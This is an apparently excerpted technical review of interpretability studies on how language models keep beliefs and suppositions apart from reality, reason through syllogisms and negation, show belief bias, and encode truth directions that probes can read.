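To test the router, they copied part of the vector at the end of a source prompt about a different object in a third colour, such as "Anna believes the bowl is green". They inserted it at the end of a question about the cup that the model would otherwise answer with "red". The answer should become "green" if the copied part held a colour, or "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if it selected a context. The answer switched to the cup's other colour every time.

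The subspace that switches to reality is largely separate from the one that switches to belief. Using either in place of the other produced at most 28% of the normal effect, just under the 30% limit the researchers set before testing Mistral and OLMo-2.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the position of the colour word could tell perfectly whether the word belonged to the belief or to reality. But the subspace that controls the colour doesn't carry this distinction to the answer. This is another case in which a probe finds information that an intervention does not show the model using.

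### Transfer between kinds of context

Steele and colleagues tested whether different contexts share a mechanism by training an eight-dimensional DAS subspace on one kind of context and applying it, unchanged, to others. For example, they checked whether a subspace trained on hypotheticals also controlled the answer for beliefs. They compared counterfactual, fictional, belief, temporal and modal contexts in three models with about 3 billion parameters.

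They summarise the results with a transfer index:

transfer index = (success on other contexts − success of a random subspace) / (success on its own context − success of a random subspace)

An index of 0 means that the subspace works no better on other contexts than a random subspace does, and 1 means that it works as well on them as on the context it was trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, the subspace succeeded in 100% of cases on its training context and about 83% on others. Random subspaces of the same size succeeded in 28% to 38% of cases across the three models. If their success rate in Qwen is 37%, the index is (83 − 37)/(100 − 37), or 0.73.

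| Model | Success on own context | Success on other contexts | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 91.5–91.6% | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. All three averages met this threshold, but at least one run in Qwen and one in Falcon3 fell below it. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. A subspace trained on the past also controlled answers about the future in 81% to 90% of cases, although this comes from one run per model.

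The index depends heavily on how often random subspaces succeed. In the earlier experiment with single directions in Qwen2.5-3B, a random direction succeeded 58% of the time. Steele and colleagues explain that swapping at full strength leaks some of the colour through any direction. With 58% as the floor, the same 83% would give an index of only 0.60. The lower floor is right here because it comes from random subspaces of the same size, but an index so close to 0.7 only weakly supports a yes-or-no conclusion.

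### A shared router or a shared colour?

Each prompt in the transfer experiments described a single context, and a swap counted as successful if the answer changed to the colour in the source prompt. A subspace that carried only the colour would also pass this test. Because "green" is the same colour in a painting and in a belief, the index may partly measure a shared value slot instead of a shared router.

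A test with a third colour, like the one about Anna and the bowl, can distinguish these. Steele and colleagues ran a version with paintings in Qwen2.5-3B. The answer switched to the target prompt's painted colour, and the source prompt's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. This is good evidence that the model has a router for paintings, but it doesn't show that the same router works for beliefs or hypotheticals.

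The results for Pythia-2.8b make it more plausible that the transfer comes from a shared representation of colours, not a shared mechanism for choosing between contexts. Pythia has the highest transfer index, yet it did no better than chance when asked for an object's colour in one of several contexts, while Qwen2.5-3B was right in 85% to 95% of cases. It would be odd if the model that is worst at choosing between contexts had the most widely shared mechanism for doing so, but it could easily have a widely shared representation of colours.

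In larger Qwen2.5 models and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "Alice believes" also had no effect on "Alice used to believe", and vice versa. At the colour word, however, a subspace trained on one kind of belief had at least 90% of its normal effect on the other. Steele and colleagues found the same pattern for a painting of a photograph and for a painting inside a belief. They conclude that combining two contexts creates a new router over the same value slot.

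They also point out that training a router to tell past beliefs from present ones isolates whatever differs between those beliefs. The lack of transfer therefore doesn't prove that the two routers have nothing in common. But they acknowledge that nobody has compared the routers of two simple non-real contexts in this way. To do so, one would train a router on hypotheticals and apply it to beliefs, using source prompts with a third colour.

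Models fail to keep some non-real contexts separate from the real one, even in their answers. When a text said that someone might believe the cup is blue but actually believes it is red, models often gave "red" for both the possible and the actual belief. They gave the right colour for the possible belief in only 4% to 62% of cases, depending on the model.

### Drawing consequences

A model that keeps two colours apart may still be unable to reason from the right one. Steele and colleagues tested this with the rule task described earlier, in which an object's colour determines whether Anna or Ben receives it. The table shows how often swapping each trained subspace changed the reported colour and the recipient:

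| Subspace trained on | Colour, Qwen2.5-3B | Recipient, Qwen2.5-3B | Colour, Falcon3-3B | Recipient, Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| Recipient | 32% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

Steele and colleagues conclude that the colour a model reports and the colour it reasons with occupy different subspaces. Each of their figures comes from a single run, so they base this conclusion on a partial replication in Falcon3 and on the angle between the subspaces. The average cosine of that angle was 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3, where 0 means a right angle.

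The second subspace may hold the conclusion the model has already computed, "Anna", rather than a colour. In Qwen2.5-3B, the DAS interventions were at layer 34 of 36, perhaps too late for a new colour to affect the recipient. In Falcon3 they were at layer 13 of 22, and changing the colour there changed the recipient about half the time. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison only suggests an explanation. Repeating the experiment at earlier layers of Qwen would test it.

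Another experiment compared colours that the text states with colours that the model has to infer. If Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but doesn't see Ben repaint it red, the model should infer that Carol thinks it is blue. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on stated beliefs had 74% of its normal effect on inferred ones, and a subspace trained on inferred beliefs had 79% of its normal effect on stated ones. For counterfactuals, the corresponding figures were 33% and 86%. The model seems to represent stated and inferred colours in partly the same way. The rule task shows a sharper separation, perhaps partly because it compares a colour with a person's name, whereas both answers in this experiment are colours.

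The rule task also describes only one context. The model has to draw a conclusion from a colour, but it doesn't first have to choose between a real colour and a supposed one.

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, studied a numerical task in which a supposition changes one thing and leaves another as it was. They trained small transformers from scratch on pairs of numbers that follow

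y = βx + u

where β is the same for every pair in a sequence and u differs from pair to pair. The model then had to say what y would have been for one of the pairs if x had been different. Suppose β is 2 and the real pair is x = 3 and y = 7. Then u must be 1, and x = 5 would have given y = 11. The model has to work out u from the real pair and keep it while changing x.

A 12-layer transformer learned to do this with nearly the smallest possible error. Transformers with attention but no MLPs also learned the task. Those with only MLPs were bound to fail, because an MLP works on each position separately and cannot see the earlier pairs without attention. The study shows that transformers can learn this kind of counterfactual reasoning when trained for it, but not that models trained on ordinary text use the same method.

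### Does the model use these subspaces?

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, found that even when DAS is restricted to linear subspaces, it can return illusory features as well as ones the model normally uses. They recommend applying DAS to the residual stream and checking the result in other ways. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept. They argue that the illusions found in practice come from how the subspaces were trained and evaluated.

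Steele and colleagues answered the worry with an ablation in their work on belief. They removed the router's part of the residual stream during an ordinary run, without inserting anything from another prompt:

h′ = h − RRᵀh

In OLMo-2-7B, removing the matching router cut accuracy on questions about beliefs from 95.6% to 0% and on questions about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or a router that belonged at another position, had almost no effect. Removing the matching routers had a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B, although its accuracy started at only 60% and 77%. This is strong evidence that both models need these routers to answer. But the test did not cover the subspaces behind the transfer index in the smaller models.

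In the companion paper, adding worked examples to the prompt helped the 7B version of Qwen2.5 give the believed and the real colour correctly, but the 3B version only learned to follow the order of the sentences. Steele and colleagues therefore treat 7B as the smallest practical size for studying how a model separates belief from reality, yet their evidence for transfer between contexts comes from models of about 3B. They reply that they use small models because researchers can intervene on the activations, and that much larger models perform the same tasks well. This shows that larger models also have the ability, but not that they use the same mechanism.

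### Other accounts of how the model finds the value

A model might also find the right colour by looking up the sentence that contains it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes such a process in Llama-3-70B. When the model reads that Bob fills a jar with beer, it links the character, the object and the contents. When a later question mentions Bob and the jar, the model uses them to find this link and retrieve "beer". The context has no separate tag, because Bob is part of the information the model uses to find the contents.

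Steele and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible. In their view, a lookback supplies a belief that the model has to infer, and the router then selects between that belief and reality. They suggest that the router may be close to the pointer that starts a lookback, but showing that they are the same would require experiments on what determines where attention heads attend.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes several simpler ways to retrieve an item from a prompt. A model can use the position of the item's group, or it can find the group that contains a word from the question. If asked about the painting, it could find the sentence with the word "painting" and take the colour from there. It would then answer correctly without representing the painting as something other than reality.

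Steele and colleagues found some evidence that the mechanism isn't tied to one wording. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". In Qwen2.5-3B, a router trained on "In the painting" worked at least 98% of the time on sentences that used "shows", "depicts" or "according to" instead. But if these sentences still name the painting, simply detecting the word "painting" would work just as well. Both papers are by the same three researchers and date from July 2026, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

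### Suppositions that contradict stored facts

A model could not have learned the cup's colour in training, so nothing in these texts contradicts a stored fact. Both the real colour and the supposed one come from the prompt. The experiments show how a model might choose between two statements, but not how it keeps a supposition apart from stored facts.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false. They used a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After fine-tuning on answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the scores of the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. A prompt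 alone also changed what the model said much more than the probe's readings. The model didn't keep the role completely separate, since the character's false beliefs scored higher relative to other falsehoods than they had before.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They replayed one conversation in which a model comes to describe itself as conscious, and another in which it talks about chakras and finally calls itself a god. On questions related to the conversation, the probe came to classify false answers as true and true answers as false. General science questions were mostly unaffected. The change was much weaker after a story that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction, so an explicit label may help a model keep a fictional world apart from the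 real one.

A change in the probe's reading doesn't prove that a model has accepted a premise. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even irrelevant context can noticeably shift a statement's position along such a direction. Neither role-play study tested for a value slot or a router.

Researchers could connect the two lines of work by giving a model the text "In the novel, the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and asking where the tower is in the novel or where it really is. Because the prompt wouldn't mention Paris, the model would have to read Rome from the prompt but recall Paris. Researchers could then test whether a router trained on cups and paintings switches the answer between the two cities. They could also compare the router with the direction that Minder and colleagues found for choosing between the prompt and the model's weights.

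## Do models have a logical mechanism that ignores content?

To work out what follows from a supposition, a model needs a way to make valid inferences. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises themselves can be false. For example, the argument "All pilots are people; all people are blond; therefore, all pilots are blond" is valid, although many pilots have dark hair. The argument "All cats are animals; some animals are pets; therefore, some cats are pets" contains only true statements but is invalid, because if nobody kept a cat, the premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false.

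A mechanism that ignores content should treat arguments of the same form alike. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, tested this with three versions of one syllogism, an argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three terms:

| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | All A are B. All B are C. | Therefore, all A are C. |
| True premises | All men are humans. All humans are mortal. | Therefore, all men are mortal. |
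| False premises | All pilots are people. All people are blond. | Therefore, all pilots are blond. |

The middle term is the one that links the premises: "B", "humans" or "people". The researchers left out the last word of the conclusion and measured

δ = logit of the correct term − logit of the middle term

A completion counts as correct if δ is positive. The experiments used 90 prompts of each version and focused mainly on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters, because GPT-2 small did much worse.

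### The circuit in GPT-2 Medium

Kim and colleagues found the circuit with two kinds of patching. In middle-term corruption, they changed only the second mention of the middle term, so that "All A are B. All B are C" became "All A are B. All D are C". The premises no longer connect, so "Therefore, all A are" should end with "B". If an activation helps to connect the premises, restoring its value from the original prompt moves the answer back towards "C".

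All-term corruption replaces every letter, as in "All D are E. All E are F", but the comparison is still between the scores of "C" and "B". The original and corrupted prompts have the same form, so restoring an original activation changes these scores only if it carries information about particular letters. This locates mover heads, which bring that information to the end of the prompt.

Together, the results suggest four steps:

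1. Heads in layers 9 to 12 notice that "A are" has occurred before and promote "B", the letter that followed it.
2. At the second "B", heads in layers 5 to 7 detect that this letter is a repeat.
3. At "C", head L11H10 attends to the second "B" and writes a signal against "B".
4. Mover heads in layers 14 to 18 carry information from "C" to the last position, where the model's preference shifts from "B" to "C".

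The weights of L11H10 directly support the third step. For nearly every letter of the alphabet, attending to the letter lowers its score. This resembles copy suppression in GPT-2 small, which also has a head labelled L11H10, though the two heads have no special connection.

Kim and colleagues describe the circuit as a form of error correction and note that a human expert would instead apply a rule of inference. But answering "B" isn't a logical error here, because "All A are B" is one of the premises and so follows from them. The circuit makes the model draw a new conclusion instead of repeating a premise, and it could do so just by avoiding the repeated term.

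An invalid argument could distinguish these possibilities. After "Some A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, some A are", "B" follows from the premises but "C" doesn't. A model that only avoids the repeated term, "B", would still answer "C". The researchers tested the circuit only on valid forms, so their results can't show whether it responds to validity.

### From letters to words

Kim and colleagues tested whether the circuit is necessary by mean-ablating its heads one after another. They tested whether it is sufficient by mean-ablating all heads outside the circuit and gradually restoring the circuit's own heads. With letters, δ fell in the first test and recovered completely in the second. The result was the same with numbers instead of letters, and with "Each … is" instead of "All … are".

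When the premises used words, the circuit was necessary whether they were true or false. It was sufficient only for true premises; with false ones, it couldn't restore the original δ on its own. The researchers conclude that other heads, which carry world knowledge, interfere with the logical mechanism.

The failed test with false premises doesn't fit this explanation well. If the other heads mainly opposed "blond" because most pilots aren't blond, disabling them should have made "blond" more likely. Instead, δ stayed below its original value, so on balance those heads helped the model reach the valid conclusion. Some of them may carry world knowledge, but the test doesn't identify which.

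Changing the subject, for example from "pilots" to another noun, gives better evidence that content has an influence, because the change shouldn't affect whether the model prefers "blond" to "people". With letters, the change left δ the same on average, but with words it reduced δ by 0.66. The effect varied greatly between prompts. Ordinary recall could explain the reduction, since "men" may raise the score of "mortal" just as "Eiffel Tower" raises the score of "Paris".

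### Does the circuit work for other forms?

Kim and colleagues also tested the circuit on all 15 syllogisms that are valid without further assumptions. They report that it is necessary and sufficient for every form that GPT-2 Medium completes with at least 60% accuracy. Grouping the forms by whether they contain a negation gives a clearer pattern:

| Forms | Accuracy | Circuit necessary | Circuit sufficient |
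|---|---|---|---|
| Four affirmative forms | 67–84% | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| "Some A are B. All B are C. So some A are C." | 43% | Yes | Yes |
| Ten forms with "no" or "not" | 4–59% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The circuit is sufficient for all five affirmative forms, including one that the model usually gets wrong, but for none of the ten with a negation, so it can't be a general mechanism for syllogisms. In the affirmative forms, the middle term would also complete a valid conclusion, so the model again only has to avoid repeating that term.

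The affirmative forms share components, but the same heads can't follow exactly the same steps in all of them. One form begins "All B are A. Some C are B". When the model reads "C", it hasn't reached the second "B" yet, so L11H10 can't attend from "C" to that "B" as it does in the original syllogism. The circuit still passed both tests for this form.

### Results in other models

The suppression pattern also appeared in the other GPT-2 models and in some other families. These are the accuracies for the newer families and the larger Pythia models:

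| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Kim and colleagues found a pattern like GPT-2 Medium's in the two Pythia models and Llama. In the Qwen models, the suppressing head acted at the last position of the prompt. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for GPT-2 Medium because it comes from patching and head weights, and the researchers picked out the suppressing heads by hand.

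Llama and Qwen do better with true premises, but both Pythia models do better with false ones. So content can affect models' answers differently even when they have similar suppression mechanisms. The researchers suspect that world knowledge interferes more in larger models. Part of their evidence is that GPT-2 XL did worse than smaller GPT-2 models on letters but better on words.

### Negating a truth value

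The circuit fails on forms with "no" and "not", so it doesn't explain how a model handles negation in logic. *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms* (Saraipour and Zhang, 2025) studies a simple case in GPT-2 small. In one type of prompt, the model only has to copy a truth value: "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is". In the other, it has to reverse it: "Statement A and statement B are opposites. Statement A is true. Statement B is". On average, the right answer's logit was 1.86 higher than the wrong answer's on the first type and 1.21 higher on the second. Those gaps make the right answer about 6.4 times as likely as the wrong one when copying and 3.4 times as likely when reversing.

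Copying relies on late attention heads that attend to "true" in the prompt and raise its score. For reversal, Saraipour and Zhang describe heads, including L9H7, L10H7 and L11H10, that attend to "true" and lower its score. MLPs then raise the score of "false", even though that word isn't in the prompt. A circuit of five heads and four MLPs recovered about 85% of the model's performance.

The result doesn't explain how the word "opposites" changes the answer. L9H7, L10H7 and L11H10 also suppress the truth value when the statements match, which works against the right answer. Ablating L10H7 improved performance on those prompts. After the MLP in layer 10, both "true" and "false" ranked near the top, so the MLP seems to promote truth values in general. Some other part of the model has to detect whether the statements match or are opposites, and the study found no important input to the suppressing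 heads from earlier heads.

The reversal also works less well in one direction. When statement A is false, GPT-2 small often answers "false" for statement B as well. Averaging the two cases can hide this. For example, if the correct answer led by 3 when it was "false" and trailed by 0.6 when it was "true", the average would still be a lead of 1.2. A model with a general operation for reversing truth values should be able to turn true into false and false into true.

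Saraipour and Zhang found that the suppressing heads mattered less in larger models, except in Pythia-1.4b. MLPs remained important for reversal in GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. But Llama ranked the wrong answer above the right one on both types of prompt, so we can't use its components to explain how a model successfully reverses a truth value.

### Logical and factual negation compared

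In GPT-2 small, different tasks use some of the same attention heads. L10H7 and L11H10 also suppress the false attribute in the "Redefine" prompts. L9H9, which helps to copy that attribute, also helps to copy "true" when two statements match. These shared heads perform copying and suppression, which can serve many purposes besides logic.

Al Mofael and colleagues traced negation to heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 small and report the same causal behaviour for "never", "does not" and "cannot". The suppressing heads are different ones, in layers 7 to 11. The two sets may perform different stages of one process, since Saraipour and Zhang looked for heads that directly change the final scores, and these tend to be in late layers. Saraipour and Zhang's reversal prompts also use "opposites" instead of "not". Testing both sets of heads on both kinds of prompt would make the comparison fairer.

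*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* reports a more abstract mechanism in Gemma-2-27B. Its prompts contain made-up words, so the model can't use stored facts about them. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a small set of features in layer 10 that respond to several forms of negation ("no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-"). They could reverse the model's logical state by intervening on these features. Ablating early features weakened later representations by about 40%, so much of the later representations doesn't depend on the early features.

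The negation signal also combines with other words well before the model chooses an answer in the factual prompts studied by Zhou and colleagues and in *How Language Models Compute Negation*. But neither study used Gemma-2-27B, and the steps could happen in a similar order without using the same features. One could test this directly by ablating the layer 10 features while the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of".

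### Rules and facts in larger models

*A Implies B* (2024) studies how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B apply logical rules. A typical problem states the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", then the facts "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true", and asks for the truth value of C. After seeing a few worked examples, the models write a short proof. In this problem, the proof should begin with "A", because that fact makes C true. Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof for about 83% of the problems with "or".

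The researchers changed the question from C to E and looked for components that changed the first word of the proof. They found four groups of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B. The first group finds the rule that ends in C, and the second carries this information to the last position. The third attends to the relevant facts, and the fourth picks out the letter "A". The process starts only when the model reads the question.

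To test whether 13 heads were sufficient, they let those heads work normally and set all the others to their values on the prompt about E. The model kept 94% of its normal preference for the right letter. Leaving out any one group of heads reduced this to 17% or less, and in most cases made the model prefer the wrong letter. Apart from the first one, the MLPs had little effect.

Much of this circuit retrieves rules and facts. The experiment is well suited to finding heads that do this, because changing the question changes which rule and facts matter. But it could miss components that apply "implies" in the same way to both questions. Gemma-2-27B provides better evidence of sensitivity to logical form, because some of its heads attend to "and" and "or" and strongly affect the answer when one word replaces the other. The researchers did not find such heads in the 9B model, but they tested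 it only on problems with "or".

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes processing that doesn't depend on particular words. Some attention heads represent a word by its role in a pattern, others predict which role comes next, and a third group retrieves the word that fills it. This supports the idea that models can work with variables, but completing a pattern from two examples is different from judging what follows from premises. *A Implies B* used only letters, so it can't show whether its circuit would still work when the conclusion is false.

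### Belief bias

People tend to accept an argument as valid when they believe its conclusion, a tendency that psychologists call belief bias. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found the same bias in ten models from the Qwen and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines" and asked whether each was valid. These are the accuracies of two models that answered without writing out their reasoning:

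| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 97% |
| Valid | False | 61% | 61% |
| Invalid | True | 68% | 91% |
| Invalid | False | 98% | 97% |

Their measure, the content effect, averages two differences in accuracy, one for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments:

content effect = ½ [(valid, true − valid, false) + (invalid, false − invalid, true)]

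The score is 0 if the truth of the conclusion has no net effect on the model's answers and 1 if it determines every answer. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.21. When the models reasoned step by step in writing, their scores fell to 0.10 and 0.01.

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested a wider range of arguments. Their CounterLogic dataset contains 1,800 problems in nine logical forms. Half have conclusions that match common knowledge, and half have conclusions that contradict it. They ran 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on this dataset and five others. The models reasoned in writing, with instructions to rely only on the premises. On average, the models answered 72% of the problems correctly when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't.

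Adding intermediate steps to CounterLogic problems that contain an "if … then" statement left this gap roughly the same. This counts against the idea that models fall back on what they know because they lose track of a long argument.

The logical form made a much larger difference. The gap was small for "If P then Q. P. Therefore, Q", but exceeded 30 percentage points for "P or Q. Not P. Therefore, Q" and for a more complex form that also contains negation. Both of the forms with large gaps also contain "or", so "not" may not be the only cause. Average accuracy was also lower for forms with negation, at about 73% compared with 84% for the others.

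Joishy and colleagues suggest that the models can perform the logical steps but fail to suppress what they know. In support, they report that the gap halved to 7 points and overall accuracy rose by 4 points when they first asked a model whether the conclusion was believable and then gave it the logical problem in a separate turn. Putting both requests in one prompt brought no improvement. After the separate question, the models' written reasoning also contained less retrieval of facts and more planning, but it doesn't show which internal components changed.

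### One mechanism or two in competition?

Belief bias could arise because models judge validity and plausibility with the same components, or because separate mechanisms both influence the final answer. Suppose one set of heads adds 2 to the score of "valid" because an argument has a valid form, and another set subtracts 3 because its conclusion is false. The total is −1, so the model answers "invalid". A single set of heads that weighs form and plausibility together could produce the same −1, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the model's answers alone.

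The larger gap for forms with negation doesn't settle it either, because world knowledge could have the same effect on every form but change the answer only where the logical signal is weak. Suppose the logical heads add 4 for an easy form but only 2 for a form with negation, while a false conclusion always subtracts 3. The easy form ends at +1, so the model answers correctly, but the form with negation ends at −1, so it answers incorrectly.

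Ablating the heads that respond to plausibility could distinguish between the accounts. If the mechanisms compete, ablation should bring the total back to +2 without affecting performance on arguments about letters. If one set of heads produces both judgements, performance on those arguments should fall too.

Bertolazzi and colleagues compared how models represent validity and plausibility. To get a validity direction, they subtracted the average activation before the answer "invalid" from the average before "valid". They got a plausibility direction in the same way by asking whether the conclusions alone were true or false. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity of the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity direction had a similarity of at most 0.13 with directions from two unrelated tasks, including telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In some late layers,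 adding or subtracting the plausibility direction also reversed judgements of validity, and vice versa.

The method could produce some of this overlap. The researchers grouped the activations by the model's own answers, not the correct ones. A biased model answers "valid" more often when the conclusion is true, so the "valid" group contains more true conclusions than the "invalid" group. The difference between the groups would then include plausibility even if the model represented validity and plausibility separately. This could also explain why models with more similar directions tended to have a larger content effect. Computing the validity direction separately for true and false conclusions would remove the problem.

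This can't be the whole explanation, though, because written reasoning greatly reduced the bias, which should also have made the groups more balanced, but didn't significantly change how similar the directions were. The same result shows that similar directions aren't enough to cause strong belief bias. The directions may overlap partly because both include a general direction for positive answers, such as "valid" and "true". Interventions worked best in late layers, where a model would be preparing such an answer, and the control tasks don't rule out this possibility because neither asked whether something was correct.

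The researchers also reduced the bias. They subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was plausible. In Qwen3-14B, the researchers report a similar fall in bias and a rise in accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%.

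Accuracy and bias therefore need separate measurements. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) combines them by multiplying accuracy by 1 minus the accuracy gap between problems where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. A model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 30 points would score 56%. The study also steers the model's activations on worded arguments towards its activations on abstract ones, then compares the resulting performance with that on purely abstract syllogisms. This comparison matters because a model can resist belief bias and still reason badly.

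## Do probes find one representation of truth across these tasks?

In two Qwen models, the direction for validity overlaps with the direction for plausibility. More broadly, a model might represent all true statements as true in the same way, whether it recalled a fact, processed a negation or followed an argument. Researchers look for this shared representation by training probes on statements known to be true or false. A truth direction is a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

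### Testing a probe on new kinds of statement

Researchers give a model complete statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and record the residual stream at the last token, usually the full stop. They train a linear probe to tell the true statements from the false ones, and the probe's weights define a direction. Then they apply the probe, without retraining it, to another kind of statement, such as negated ones.

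Probes are usually evaluated by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives about 0.5. If two true statements score 5 and 2, and two false ones score 3 and 1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

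An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. The activations still contain the information needed to separate the two, since reversing the sign of the probe's scores would turn an AUROC of 0.02 into 0.98.

A flexible probe might find a pattern in any network, trained or not. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights and training four types of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four types with the model's normal weights. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training.

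### Why negated statements came out backwards

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell showed that a small neural network could detect from a model's activations whether an affirmative statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the network failed when they added "not" to the statements. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark got probes to work on both kinds of statement by training them on both, but it remained unclear why training on affirmative statements alone wasn't enough.

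Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation. They used true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and described each activation a as approximately

a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements on the same topic with the same polarity. The number τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-dependent one. This gives four cases:

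| Statement | τ | p | τp | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | +1 | +1 | +1 | μ + t_G + t_P |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. | −1 | +1 | −1 | μ − t_G − t_P |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome. | +1 | −1 | −1 | μ + t_G − t_P |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris. | −1 | −1 | +1 | μ − t_G + t_P |

True statements fall on the positive side of the direction t_G, whether they are affirmative or negated. On t_P, true affirmative statements fall on the positive side and true negated ones on the negative side. Bürger and colleagues tested both directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, on topics they had not used to find the directions. Along t_G, the AUROC for separating true from false statements was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar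 pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2 models.

The product τp is +1 for the two statements that mention Paris and −1 for the two that mention Rome, so t_P tracks whether the tower and the city belong together, regardless of "not". To get from this match to the truth of the statement, a model has to multiply it by the polarity. A sum of independent contributions can't do this, for the same reason that it can't handle "not" in factual recall.

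A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell t_G from t_P, because the two always have the same sign in its training data. It learns something like their sum. Suppose for simplicity that the probe is exactly t_G + t_P and that the two directions are at right angles. The average score of true statements minus that of false ones is then

- affirmative statements: 2(|t_G|² + |t_P|²)
- negated statements: 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

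The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, reverses the labels if t_P is longer, and can't separate the statements if the two vectors are the same length.

### The reversal disappears in later layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32. They used nine tasks:

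| Task | What the statement involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting in a list of two | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting in a list of five | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany. |
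| F5 | Two counts in a list of six | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

A probe trained on F0 was nearly perfect on other F0 statements from layer 4 onward. But its AUROC on the negated statements of F1 was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. It recovered in the middle layers, where the same kind of probe worked well on both F0 and F1.

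Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction accounts for. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 0.38 and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more, and the polarity-dependent direction's share was falling.

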